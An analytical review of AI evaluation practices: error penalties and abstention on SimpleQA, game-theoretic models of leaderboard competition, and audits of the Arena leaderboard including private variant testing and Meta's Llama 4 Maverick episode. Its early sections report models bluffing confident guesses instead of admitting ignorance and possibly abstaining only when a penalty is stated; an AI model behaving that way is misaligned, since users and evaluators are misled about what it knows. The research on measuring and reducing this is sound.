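The technique is worthwhile even when the penalty is unstated. When Kalai and colleagues applied a penalty of 1 to the ordinary test without telling the models, the technique raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 28 and helped the other three models too. The penalty stops the scoring from favouring guesses, and stating it also lets models adjust. Without the technique, GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 18 once the question mentioned the penalty, and Grok 4's rose from 2 to 22. Claude Opus 4.5, which had abstained on about a third of the questions, gained 9 points of accuracy just from being told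 to guess.

But the models did not adjust enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the technique, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on everything.

### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

An open rubric is useful only if models respond to it, and other researchers have found a weaker response than Kalai and colleagues did. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports how a range of models performed on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and a set of school mathematics problems under penalties of different sizes. The models answered almost every question, even when the penalties were so large that the models should have abstained on most. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) similarly describes leading models as "penalty-blind".

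By contrast, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained more often when its confidence was low and when the instructions set a higher threshold. When the instructions set no threshold, it abstained only when its confidence fell below about 39%. Kalai and colleagues' results fall in between, since their models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but by too little. The type of question may explain some of the disagreement. SimpleQA tests recall, and models may be better at detecting that they can't recall a name than that they have made a mistake in a long calculation.

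Developers can also train models to abstain rather than answer wrongly. *Honesty over Accuracy* rewarded models during training with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and a penalty for a wrong answer, and the size of the penalty changed how readily the models abstained. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But in the *Honesty over Accuracy* experiments, models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model trained to adapt to whatever penalty it was given. Open rubrics test this ability to adapt, which is still difficult for models.

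If developers did train for open rubrics, models might learn to be careful only when they see a sentence such as "you lose three points for a mistake", and go on bluffing otherwise. Real users almost never state a penalty. Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary questions are more realistic for this reason, and that hidden penalties suited to each question could test whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. They reply that a model that can't tell an exam from a conversation will treat everything as an exam, and that people also guess more in exams than in daily life.

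This reply is only partly convincing. A good score on an open rubric shows that a model can abstain when told the penalty for a wrong answer, but it is weaker evidence that the model will admit ignorance to someone who just asks a question. A benchmark could test both by penalising wrong answers on every question but stating the penalty on only some of them.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to rely less on such cues by training a model to state a confidence level with each answer. The reward depends on how that level would have performed across the whole range of thresholds, from a "test-taker" mode that always guesses to a "fully honest" one, so the model doesn't need to know the penalty in advance. A hospital, for example, could hide every answer below 95% confidence, while a quiz app could show every answer.

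### Would users put up with it?

In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing, an assistant professor of mathematics, objects that users want confident answers to whatever they ask and would leave a chatbot that kept answering "I don't know". Checking whether an answer is reliable also takes more computing power than just giving it. The technique that Kalai and colleagues tested, for example, requires generating two answers to every question and comparing them. Xing concludes that the business incentives in consumer AI work against reducing hallucinations.

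Users would see far fewer abstentions than the SimpleQA results suggest, because most of their questions are easier. They would also lose little when a model abstained, if GPT-5-mini is typical, because more than nine in ten of its abstentions would otherwise have been wrong answers. A benchmark with an error penalty also does not force a developer to sell a cautious product, since a company could build a model that abstains reliably at any confidence threshold and then set a low threshold for casual chat.

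Still, Xing could easily be right about what users want. Kalai and colleagues did not test how users react when a model declines to answer. If users prefer confident guesses, developers would still have that reason to supply them even if benchmarks were rescored.

### An incentive is not yet an effect

Three of the four authors (Kalai, Nachum and Zhang) disclosed that they have worked for OpenAI. The fourth, Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, declared no competing interests. The argument suits OpenAI in some ways. It shifts part of the blame for hallucinations from the companies that build models to the people who run benchmarks, and its main example makes a newer OpenAI model look better than its accuracy score does.

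This is a weak reason to doubt the mathematics, which anyone can check, or the experiment, whose code and questions are public. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in every column of the experiment's results, and GPT-5 mini and o4-mini differed in the same direction on the FACTS questions as in OpenAI's own figures.

Kalai and colleagues also claim that developers respond to this incentive, writing that scores are "effectively optimized throughout LLM development", from the choice of data to the choice of algorithms. Those who work at OpenAI are in a good position to know this, but the paper includes no evidence of it, such as a model version that a company rejected because it abstained too much, or a rise in guessing after a leaderboard became popular. The paper establishes that accuracy scoring rewards guessing, but not that developers respond to that reward, and OpenAI says in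 its own post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

The paper also leaves open how much of the guessing is due to incentives. A model may give a false answer because its training discouraged it from admitting ignorance, or because it can't tell that it is ignorant. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them experimentally. New scoring rules would help with the second cause only if they led developers to make models better at recognising what they don't know.

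Some evidence suggests that developers can resist the incentive. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini and abstained about fifty times as often. Companies facing the same benchmarks have also differed widely in how often their models abstain. When Wei and colleagues ran SimpleQA in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 1% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 35%. GPT-4o had the higher accuracy, 38% against 29%, but a penalty of one point per wrong answer would have put Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead, at −7 points per hundred questions against −23.

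## Models of competition for rank, checked against rating data

A developer's rank depends on its rivals' choices as well as the scoring rule. Economists study such situations as games, in which each player chooses the best response to the others' choices. If no player could gain by changing only its own choice, the game is at a Nash equilibrium. Four papers from 2026 treat competition for rank as a game, and one also looks for its predicted patterns in two and a half years of Arena ratings.

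### Investing to win votes

In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Naveen Raman, Fei Fang and Yiling Chen imagine developers that each divide their investment among several capabilities, such as maths, coding and creative writing. A developer's payoff is the share of comparisons it expects to win against its rivals, minus what it spends. For developer $i$ this is

$$u_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\sum_k w_k\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk}) - c(x_i)$$

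$\theta_{ik}$ is how good developer $i$'s model is at capability $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that capability. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two developers' levels into a probability of winning, much as Arena's formula does with ratings. The sums average this probability over all capabilities and all $N-1$ rivals, and $c(x_i)$ is the cost of the developer's total investment. Each developer has a production function, which determines how much capability a given investment produces.

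Developers can end up building similar models without imitating one another. Those with the same production function face the same problem, so the game has an equilibrium in which they all build identical models. If their production functions are merely similar, their models will be similar too, provided that small changes in those functions shift the equilibrium only slightly.

Developers can end up specialising if they are good at different things. Suppose A and B compete in maths and writing, which count equally. A gets four times as much out of any investment in maths as B does, B has the same advantage in writing, and each unit of investment costs the equivalent of 5.6 percentage points of win rate. In equilibrium A invests one unit in maths and nothing in writing, and B does the opposite. A then wins two thirds of the maths comparisons and one third of the writing ones. A little more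 investment in maths would gain A only what it cost, and a first small investment in writing would gain half its cost. If A were as good at writing as B, that first investment would return twice its cost, and A would make it. (Each developer wins half its comparisons overall, as it would have done if neither had spent anything.)

Developers with different strengths can still build similar models. In another of the paper's examples, one of two capabilities carries 65% of the weight. Two developers with very different production functions both build models roughly 14 times as strong at that capability as at the other, because each has its own way of getting good at it. Whoever sets the weights of a widely used evaluation could therefore push quite different companies in the same direction.

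*Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) also assumes that developers want to win as many comparisons as possible, but it gives each developer a fixed total of quality to spread across tasks. Users choose a model separately for each task and sometimes choose the worse one. In the main example, the existing model has a quality of 5 on each of two tasks, and a new entrant has a total of 8 or 12 to divide between them. The last column below follows from the same formula.

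| Entrant's quality on the two tasks | Users who choose it on each task | Average share | Average quality users get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 27% and 27% | 27% | 4.7 |
| 8 and 0 | 95% and 1% | 48% | 6.4 |
| 6 and 6 | 73% and 73% | 73% | 5.7 |
| 12 and 0 | over 99% and 1% | 50% | 8.5 |

A weaker entrant wins more often by specialising, while a stronger one wins more often by being equally good at both tasks. Users would be better off with a specialist in either case, because they could use it for one task and the existing model for the other. Donahue and Raghavan prove that any sufficiently strong entrant that maximises its win rate will be equally good at both tasks. When two existing rivals make small improvements, both gain most on the task where they are most evenly matched, so they both work on that task and hinder each other.

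Donahue and Raghavan propose a weighted win rate, which multiplies a model's chance of being chosen by the quality of its answer. Under this rule, the stronger entrant would score a total of 12 across the two tasks for specialising and 8.8 for evening out. Voters would have to rate the quality of answers, perhaps out of five, as well as choose the one they preferred. People often rate quality inaccurately, which is why leaderboards use preferences instead.

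In this game, ranking by win rate also favours a worthless answer over an abstention, much as accuracy scoring favours a guess. Users make mistakes, so a few choose the worthless answer, but nobody can choose a model that declines to answer. The weighted rule gives both zero, which removes the reward for a worthless answer but adds none for admitting ignorance.

### Closer ratings, different strengths

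Raman and colleagues used Arena's ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, in eight categories of prompt. The field became much more crowded from July 2024, as the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61% and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, so the crowding was not just due to a few companies adding more of their own models.

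Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the same trend at the top, also from Arena's ratings. The gap between the first and fourth models was about 97 points in the previous year's edition and 22 in March 2026. By Arena's formula, the first would have beaten the fourth in 64% of votes at the earlier gap and 53% at the later one. Meta's ratings, however, have been flat since early 2025, and the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) grew from 7 points in August 2024 to 49 in March 2026.

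Raman and colleagues then asked whether developers improve most where they are furthest behind. For 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers got a new highest-rated model, they compared the old model's gap to its best rival in each category with the new model's gain there. A developer that was 10 points further behind in a category gained 4.8 points more in it (margin of error about 2.5 to 7.1). The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

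To compare developers' strengths, they subtracted each developer's overall level and each category's overall level from the ratings. The remainder shows where a developer's best model does better or worse than its general standing would suggest. In every quarter, Anthropic's did worse on English prompts and Cohere's did better in creative writing. The remainder kept the same sign in every quarter for 29 of the 104 combinations of developer and category. Random signs would almost never produce so many, although the quarters aren't fully independent, since the same model can remain a developer's best for several of them.

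They also found that developers' profiles were on average no more alike than profiles made by randomly shuffling the ratings. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because subtracting each category's average removes whatever all the developers have in common, so the average similarity must be close to zero. The size of the remaining differences, which is more informative, grew at first and then shrank.

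The rating data therefore partly support the theory of isomorphism, which predicts that organisations in one field become alike. Developers' overall levels have clearly converged. Their profiles still differ, and some strengths lasted the whole period, but the differences have recently been shrinking. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found further signs of variety among 34 models from ten labs. Scores on coding and science questions tended to rise together, but how closely one followed the other varied fivefold between labs, with Google and DeepSeek at the extremes. These estimates are rough because there were only three or four models per lab on average.

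Customers have also spread out across developers. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, the effective number of developers in use rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Raman and colleagues find this encouraging, since it could mean that people are choosing models for their distinct strengths. But it could equally mean that the models have become interchangeable and people are choosing on price.

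Ratings in eight categories can miss other ways in which models are alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models' answers to open-ended questions were 71% to 82% similar on average and sometimes shared whole phrases. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that, in almost every language tested, answers from different model families resembled one another more than different people's answers did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

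None of the eight Arena categories measures honesty, so these ratings would not show whether developers had all moved towards confident guessing or away from it.

### What else could explain the convergence

Raman and colleagues do not claim that evaluation caused any of this. They point out that competition and model development change together, which makes it very hard to separate cause from effect. There is also no comparison group of developers who worked without leaderboards.

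One alternative explanation for the similarity between models is that developers share techniques. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) collected forecasts on 568 questions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. It suggests overlapping training data, similar post-training and a common architecture as possible causes. Any of these could make models alike even without public rankings.

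Diminishing returns could also bring ratings together, because a weaker model has more easy improvements left to make. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes earlier theoretical work showing that on a measure with a ceiling, cheaper models eventually catch up with expensive ones because both end up near the ceiling. Arena ratings have no formal ceiling, but two strong models will still get similar ratings if most voters' prompts are too easy to separate them.

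Raman and colleagues include diminishing returns in their own game, where rivalry gives developers a reason to catch up and diminishing returns make it possible. Their data offer little support for the role of rivalry. If developers were responding to rivals, they should gain more in categories where a rival is stronger. But when the rival's strength was 10 points higher, the developer's new model scored 0.8 points lower, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. A small response to rivals is still possible, but a developer's own weakness predicted its gains much better.

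Regression to the mean is a more mundane possibility. If a model gets unlucky votes in maths, it will seem further behind than it is, and its successor will seem to have improved more than it did. Raman and colleagues corrected for this, which only lowered their estimate from 4.87 points to 4.80. As a further check, they split 116,257 Arena votes at random into two halves and rated the same models on each. Luck alone produced an apparent catch-up of about 1 point for every 10 points of gap, so it could account for perhaps a fifth of the effect. (These votes covered only four months and three of the eight categories.)

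Neither check accounts for bad luck in building the model. A training run can go wrong and leave a model unusually poor at maths, and the next release would probably return to the developer's normal standard even without a leaderboard. Since the analysis compares each developer with its own average in each category, some of the catch-up is likely to be this return to normal.

### Overtaking without a better model

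Whatever caused the crowding, it makes small advantages more valuable, even ones that don't come from a better model.

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) assumes that each developer has a model of fixed general ability and chooses only how much extra training to give it for the benchmark. A developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of that training, and it knows exactly how able its rivals' models are. The paper proves that no developer would do this training in an equilibrium. The ranking in any equilibrium must match the models' true abilities, so the developer in last place gains nothing from its training and would do better to stop. The developer above it can then stay ahead without training, and the same reasoning applies to each higher rank in turn.

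But an equilibrium without training lasts only if overtaking is expensive. If the developer in fifth place can pass the one in fourth for less than the extra place is worth, it will do so, and the developer it passed will have a reason to respond. The game then has no equilibrium in which each developer settles on a fixed amount of training. Chen and colleagues think this is generally true of current benchmarks, especially those where the leading models score nearly the same.

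They tested how little extra training a model needs to overtake another, using five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model and Winogrande, a benchmark that tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. They estimate that 18 extra training steps, or 144 examples, would be enough to change the order of the models as released. They then studied a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the tester gives every model the same training for the benchmark before scoring it. After 3,000 steps of this, they estimate that a developer would need another 384,668 steps to change the order. That estimate is very uncertain because it extends fitted curves far beyond the training they ran, but the curves do flatten, which is why the remedy works.

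Tune-before-test requires computing power from the tester, and it partly measures how well a model learns during the test rather than what it could do beforehand. Companies that keep model parameters private would also have to let the tester train their models.

Chen and colleagues treat all training for a benchmark as waste, because ability in their game is fixed, while Raman and colleagues treat every investment as a real improvement. Actual post-training is presumably part waste and part real improvement. Whether competition for rank is harmful depends heavily on the proportions, which cannot be derived from either game.

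### Why submitting copies can pay

In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) consider the even easier tactic of submitting several near-copies of one model. They assume that a developer wants one of its models to come first on a leaderboard it cares about, such as the one for all models or the one for open-weight models, and doesn't mind how badly its other models do. Voters in this game follow Arena's formula exactly, but the number of votes is limited, so every rating includes some luck.

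Each copy collects its own votes, which gives the developer another chance at a lucky rating. Suppose ten developers have equally good models, so each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them submits five copies, it owns five of the 14 models in the contest, so its chance rises to 5/14, or 36%, and each rival's falls to 7%. The copies also change which opponents each model meets, which can help or hurt the developer. Hays and colleagues prove that with enough models and votes, this effect is too small to cancel the benefit of the extra chances, as long as the copied model has a realistic but uncertain chance of winning.

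They estimated the possible gains by treating Arena's ratings of 1 January 2026 as correct and simulating votes from them. In the coding, expert and multi-turn rankings, where Arena had fewer than 30 votes for each pair of models, one extra copy could lift some models by about eight places on average. The gains were much smaller in the main text ranking, which has more votes per pair, and almost disappeared for the very best models. Copying would therefore help a company in the middle of a specialist ranking more than one competing for first place overall, though the simulations don't show that any company does it.

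Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank, under which each developer must rank its own models in advance. Arena would then cap each model's rating at the lowest rating among the models its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer submits two copies of a model, A and B, and ranks A first. If A gets 1450 and B gets 1460 by luck, the rule cuts B to 1450. If A gets 1460 and B gets 1450, nothing changes. Either way, the developer's best rating is A's, just as if it had never submitted B. Arena wouldn't need to work out which models are copies, which would be difficult if companies kept the details of their models private.

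In the simulations, this removed almost all the benefit of copying. It also made the overall ranking more accurate, even when developers were moderately wrong about the order of their own models. But a developer that cared mainly about the open-weight leaderboard could deliberately misreport the order, placing its open model above a better closed one so that an unlucky rating for the closed model wouldn't drag the open one down. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the rule separately within each leaderboard to prevent this. They also describe a version that ignores the developer's order once there are enough votes to separate two models clearly.

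They admit that a patient company could still get round the rule if Arena let developers revise their lists. It could submit one copy, wait for the result, then add another at the top of its list, and repeat this until a copy scored well by chance. They also assume that every submitted model appears in the public ranking. They argue that testing models privately before release need not distort that ranking if Arena discards the private votes and collects new ones once the model is public.

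## Audits of the Arena leaderboard

In theory, a developer can raise its rank on Arena by entering several versions of the same model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) looked for companies doing this. They released their audit in April 2025 and later presented it at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. It covers 243 models from 42 developers and draws on about two million battles, Arena's name for contests between two anonymous models.

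Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, or for its research arm. The audit grew out of a complaint in November 2024, when Cohere researchers asked Arena why voters saw their open-weight model Aya Expanse so much less often than proprietary models. During these discussions, they learned that some developers were testing several variants in private. The authors disclose all of this in the paper. Cohere stood to gain from most of the changes the authors recommend, so their counts are more trustworthy than their opinions about fairness.

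### Finding the hidden variants

Arena leaves unreleased models out of the data it publishes, so Singh and colleagues had to look for them on the site. From January to March 2025 they used a script to run 5,864 battles, about 150 a day. The script asked the models to identify themselves, then asked an easy question, such as the capital of England, so that it could vote for a tie. Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the audit should have had no effect on the ratings.

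A model codenamed "kronus", for example, answered 73 times that it was Llama, trained by Meta. Singh and colleagues attributed 27 unreleased models on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4. They attributed ten to Google and seven to Amazon, and found none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images.

Some of these attributions are uncertain. Seven of Meta's 27 rest on only one to four answers each. Models can also misidentify their developer. Some of Arena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, and Singh and colleagues recognised them by their codenames. Without the seven doubtful cases, Meta would still have had 20, twice as many as Google, and Arena did not dispute the count in its reply. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still gives the figure as 27 but no longer names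 Meta.

### What the best of 27 is worth

Suppose a developer submits 27 variants that are all equally good. Their ratings will still differ, because each variant meets different voters and prompts. When a model faces opponents of about its own strength, the standard error of its rating (the typical size of the random error) is roughly

$$\frac{347}{\sqrt{\text{number of votes}}}$$

With 3,000 votes, the usual target at the time, a rating's standard error is 6.3 points. The highest of 27 independent, normally distributed results is on average 2.0 standard errors above the true value, so the top-scoring variant's rating will be about 12.7 points too high. This error is small, but it is about as large as the gap between fourth and ninth place in the sample leaderboard from 2025. With 1,000 votes per variant, the rating would be 22 points too high.

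This gain is pure luck, so it fades as new votes come in. If the chosen variant collects another 3,000 votes after its release and Arena pools them with the first 3,000, the expected error halves to about 6 points. The expected error falls to zero if Arena discards the first 3,000 and counts only the new votes.

Real variants differ in how much voters like them, so the highest score reflects both luck and voters' actual preferences. The table splits the gain from picking the highest score into these two parts for 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, assuming that their true ratings also follow a normal distribution.

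| Standard deviation of true ratings | Best score, in points above the average variant | Real advantage | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 10 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 | 42 | 38 | 4 |

The more the variants differ, the more a developer gains from testing them, and the smaller the share of that gain that comes from luck. The part that isn't luck persists as new votes come in. If the developer releases the winning variant, the public gets a more popular model, which Arena regards as a service, saying, "A good benchmark should help people find the best model." But a rival that tested only one variant is at a disadvantage, and voters may have liked the winner for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

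The dispute was most heated over how large the gain was in practice. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that Singh and colleagues' simulation used an arbitrary spread of ratings. The objection is fair, because the main text of their paper reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, which requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, while a summary in the same paper reports 100 points from just ten variants, which requires a much larger one. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 points expected from 50 identical variants, so the estimate seems to cover only luck. LMArena argued that any larger gain must come from "substantial model improvements". Measuring how much Meta's variants differed would require the ratings of the ones it discarded, which are private.

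Singh and colleagues also tried the tactic on Arena. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the gap was ordinary noise because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. That was correct, but a company with several tries can exploit such noise. Two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but one pair is far too little evidence to estimate the spread among Meta's 27 variants.

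Testing 27 variants would give a developer less of an advantage on a fixed benchmark. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, point out that variants of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, so their scores rise and fall together. In their illustrative scenarios, 27 such variants needed the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. This correlation should matter less on Arena, where each variant gets its own voters and prompts.

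### Who could test in private

Singh and colleagues described private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier version of the rules, does allow developers to test unreleased models anonymously. But it does not spell out that they may test many variants of one model, and Arena promised in its reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that all developers could test multiple variants.

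Arena also denied favouring anyone. It said any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and large labs submitted more because they developed more models. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

Singh and colleagues count four private variants from Cohere on the main leaderboard. They report that Cohere had never tested a private variant before the audit and submitted these four to measure the benefit of private testing. Cohere's tests show that a company that knew to ask could take part, but not whether smaller developers knew. The absence of academic labs could mean either that nobody told them or that they had no variants worth testing, and the published data aren't enough to tell which.

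### Unequal votes and retired models

Private testing gives developers data as well as ratings. A developer that hosts its own model sees every prompt Arena users send it, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving that model. Developers also get more data when their models appear in more battles. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while the developers of 83 open-weight models had together received 29.7%.

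Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of its battles, and that the audit's figure of 8.8% left out open-weight models such as Llama. The figures differ mainly because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately from open-weight ones. In the published paper, fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and the two categories together received 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

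They also agree that Arena showed some models far more often than others. On 28 February 2025, OpenAI's new GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 battles that the script recorded. The highest daily share for any model from Ai2, a non-profit lab, was 6 of 175. This tenfold gap is too large to be luck, although the daily samples are small and using each developer's best day favours companies with many models. Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience. That is a reasonable way to run a website, but it gives the most data to companies that are already ahead.

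Arena also stops showing old models. It officially listed 47 as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models hardly appeared in battles in March and April 2025. Announced and unannounced removals together covered 88% of open-weight models, 89% of open-source models and 80% of proprietary models. The difference is real but smaller than the paper's language about disadvantage suggests.

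Retiring models from battles can distort leaderboard ratings, because the prompts change over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but left the battles early would be rated too low. Singh and colleagues simulated a change in prompts with four models and found that retiring one of them halfway through altered the final order. The simulated change was drastic, however, with one model going from losing 90% of its contests against a rival to winning 80%. The simulation shows that the problem can occur, but not how much it affected Arena.

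### Training on Arena's data

To test how much Arena data helped, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, with Arena battles making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested all three versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects.

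| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%. If human voters had judged the same way, the gain would equal about 200 points of Arena rating. Arena replied that the experiment was not evidence about its leaderboard, because a language model had done all the judging. ArenaHard ranks existing models in nearly the same order as Arena's voters do, with a correlation of 98.6%. But training that raises one score may not raise the other by as much, so Arena is right that nobody has demonstrated a 112% gain on its own leaderboard.

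The weakest step in the audit is Singh and colleagues' conclusion from the MMLU scores that the benefit was specific to Arena. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, which a short round of training on conversations would probably not improve much, even if it made the model better at conversation in general. Open-ended prompts from another source would have been a better check. Neither test measured whether the answers had become more or less truthful.

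There is better evidence that the data give developers some of the prompts used in future battles. Of the prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% were sent to them again word for word in January 2025. A company that trained on one month's prompts would therefore have trained on some of the next month's, even though Arena's supposed advantage over fixed benchmarks is that its questions are always new.

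### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it reported an Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model (announcement reproduced in Willison, 2025). That put Maverick in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta released a different version to the public. AI researchers found that Meta had acknowledged this in fine print in its documentation, according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*.

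Arena did not think this was enough. In the statement Willison also reproduced, it said Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and added the released version to the leaderboard. By 12 April the released version was in 32nd place (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with*, 2025). It ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time, according to Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

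The Decoder cautioned that score differences between models were often marginal, so a fall of 30 places sounds worse than it is. But luck in the voting probably explains little of the fall, because Meta had customised the experimental version for human preference in a way voters really did like, and then released a different version.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, LeCun said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that LeCun was leaving to found a start-up and harshly criticised Meta's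 AI work in general. Still, his account of Arena matches what Meta had already disclosed. There is less evidence for the suggestion that Meta did the same on other benchmarks.

Meta built a version of Llama 4 to please Arena's voters but released a different one for download. The case is therefore better evidence that leaderboards corrupt the public record than that they corrupt AI models, though it is often cited as proof of the second. The worry about honesty applies more directly to companies that release the variant voters liked best. Singh and colleagues think this is common, because developers often finish with several candidates of similar overall quality and could easily choose the one with a clear lead on Arena. This is plausible, but they did not observe any company doing so.

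### What Arena changed

Before the audit, Arena could list a newly released model once it had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing. A variant that scored well by luck could therefore enter the public leaderboard with an inflated score. In its policy of 27 May 2025, LMArena (2025) promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. That September, it extended this to every model that had gone through anonymous testing, giving each a "preliminary" tag until it has enough new votes (Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026).

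Other changes address the Llama 4 problem. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), in its 30 April version, requires a developer that wants a score before its model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested and public models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days.

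Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's current rules, set out in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Developers get the results privately, and only released models join the leaderboard |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test multiple variants, with no stated limit except the site's capacity |
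| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No quota |
| Choose the pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | A public list of all models retired from battles |

Arena has thus fully accepted one recommendation and partly accepted another, on sampling. Since July 2025 it has also given less weight to battles between models that appear often, to keep unequal exposure from biasing the ratings. However, reweighting cannot make up for the votes a retired model lacks on later prompts.

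Fresh votes correct well for luck, but they don't remove the larger gain in the table of 27 variants, which comes from finding a version that voters really prefer. Arena sees no need to correct for that gain. It shares conversations from private tests with developers to help them improve their models, so a company can tune a model to voters' taste with Arena's help and without revealing how many versions it tried.

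Outsiders may also have less data to check than Arena once promised. Its May 2025 policy committed it to sharing all the votes behind the public leaderboard from that July. By April 2026 the policy no longer included that commitment, and Arena now promises to release "a fraction of the data". Arena says this is enough for anyone to audit the leaderboard. It may be enough to check Arena's calculations, but not to count the variants that developers discarded.

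### Vote manipulation and later audits

Dishonest voters could also distort Arena's ranking. Huang and colleagues and Min and colleagues showed in 2025 that determined voters could push a chosen model up the ranking at low cost. Very few votes may be needed when the leaders are close. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a finding that dropping 0.003% of Arena's votes, or three in every 100,000, was enough to change which model came first. Arena limits how many votes can come from one internet address, screens out bots and, since September 2025, removes votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. These studies show that manipulation is possible but don't show that any developer has done it, and Singh and colleagues did not look for it.

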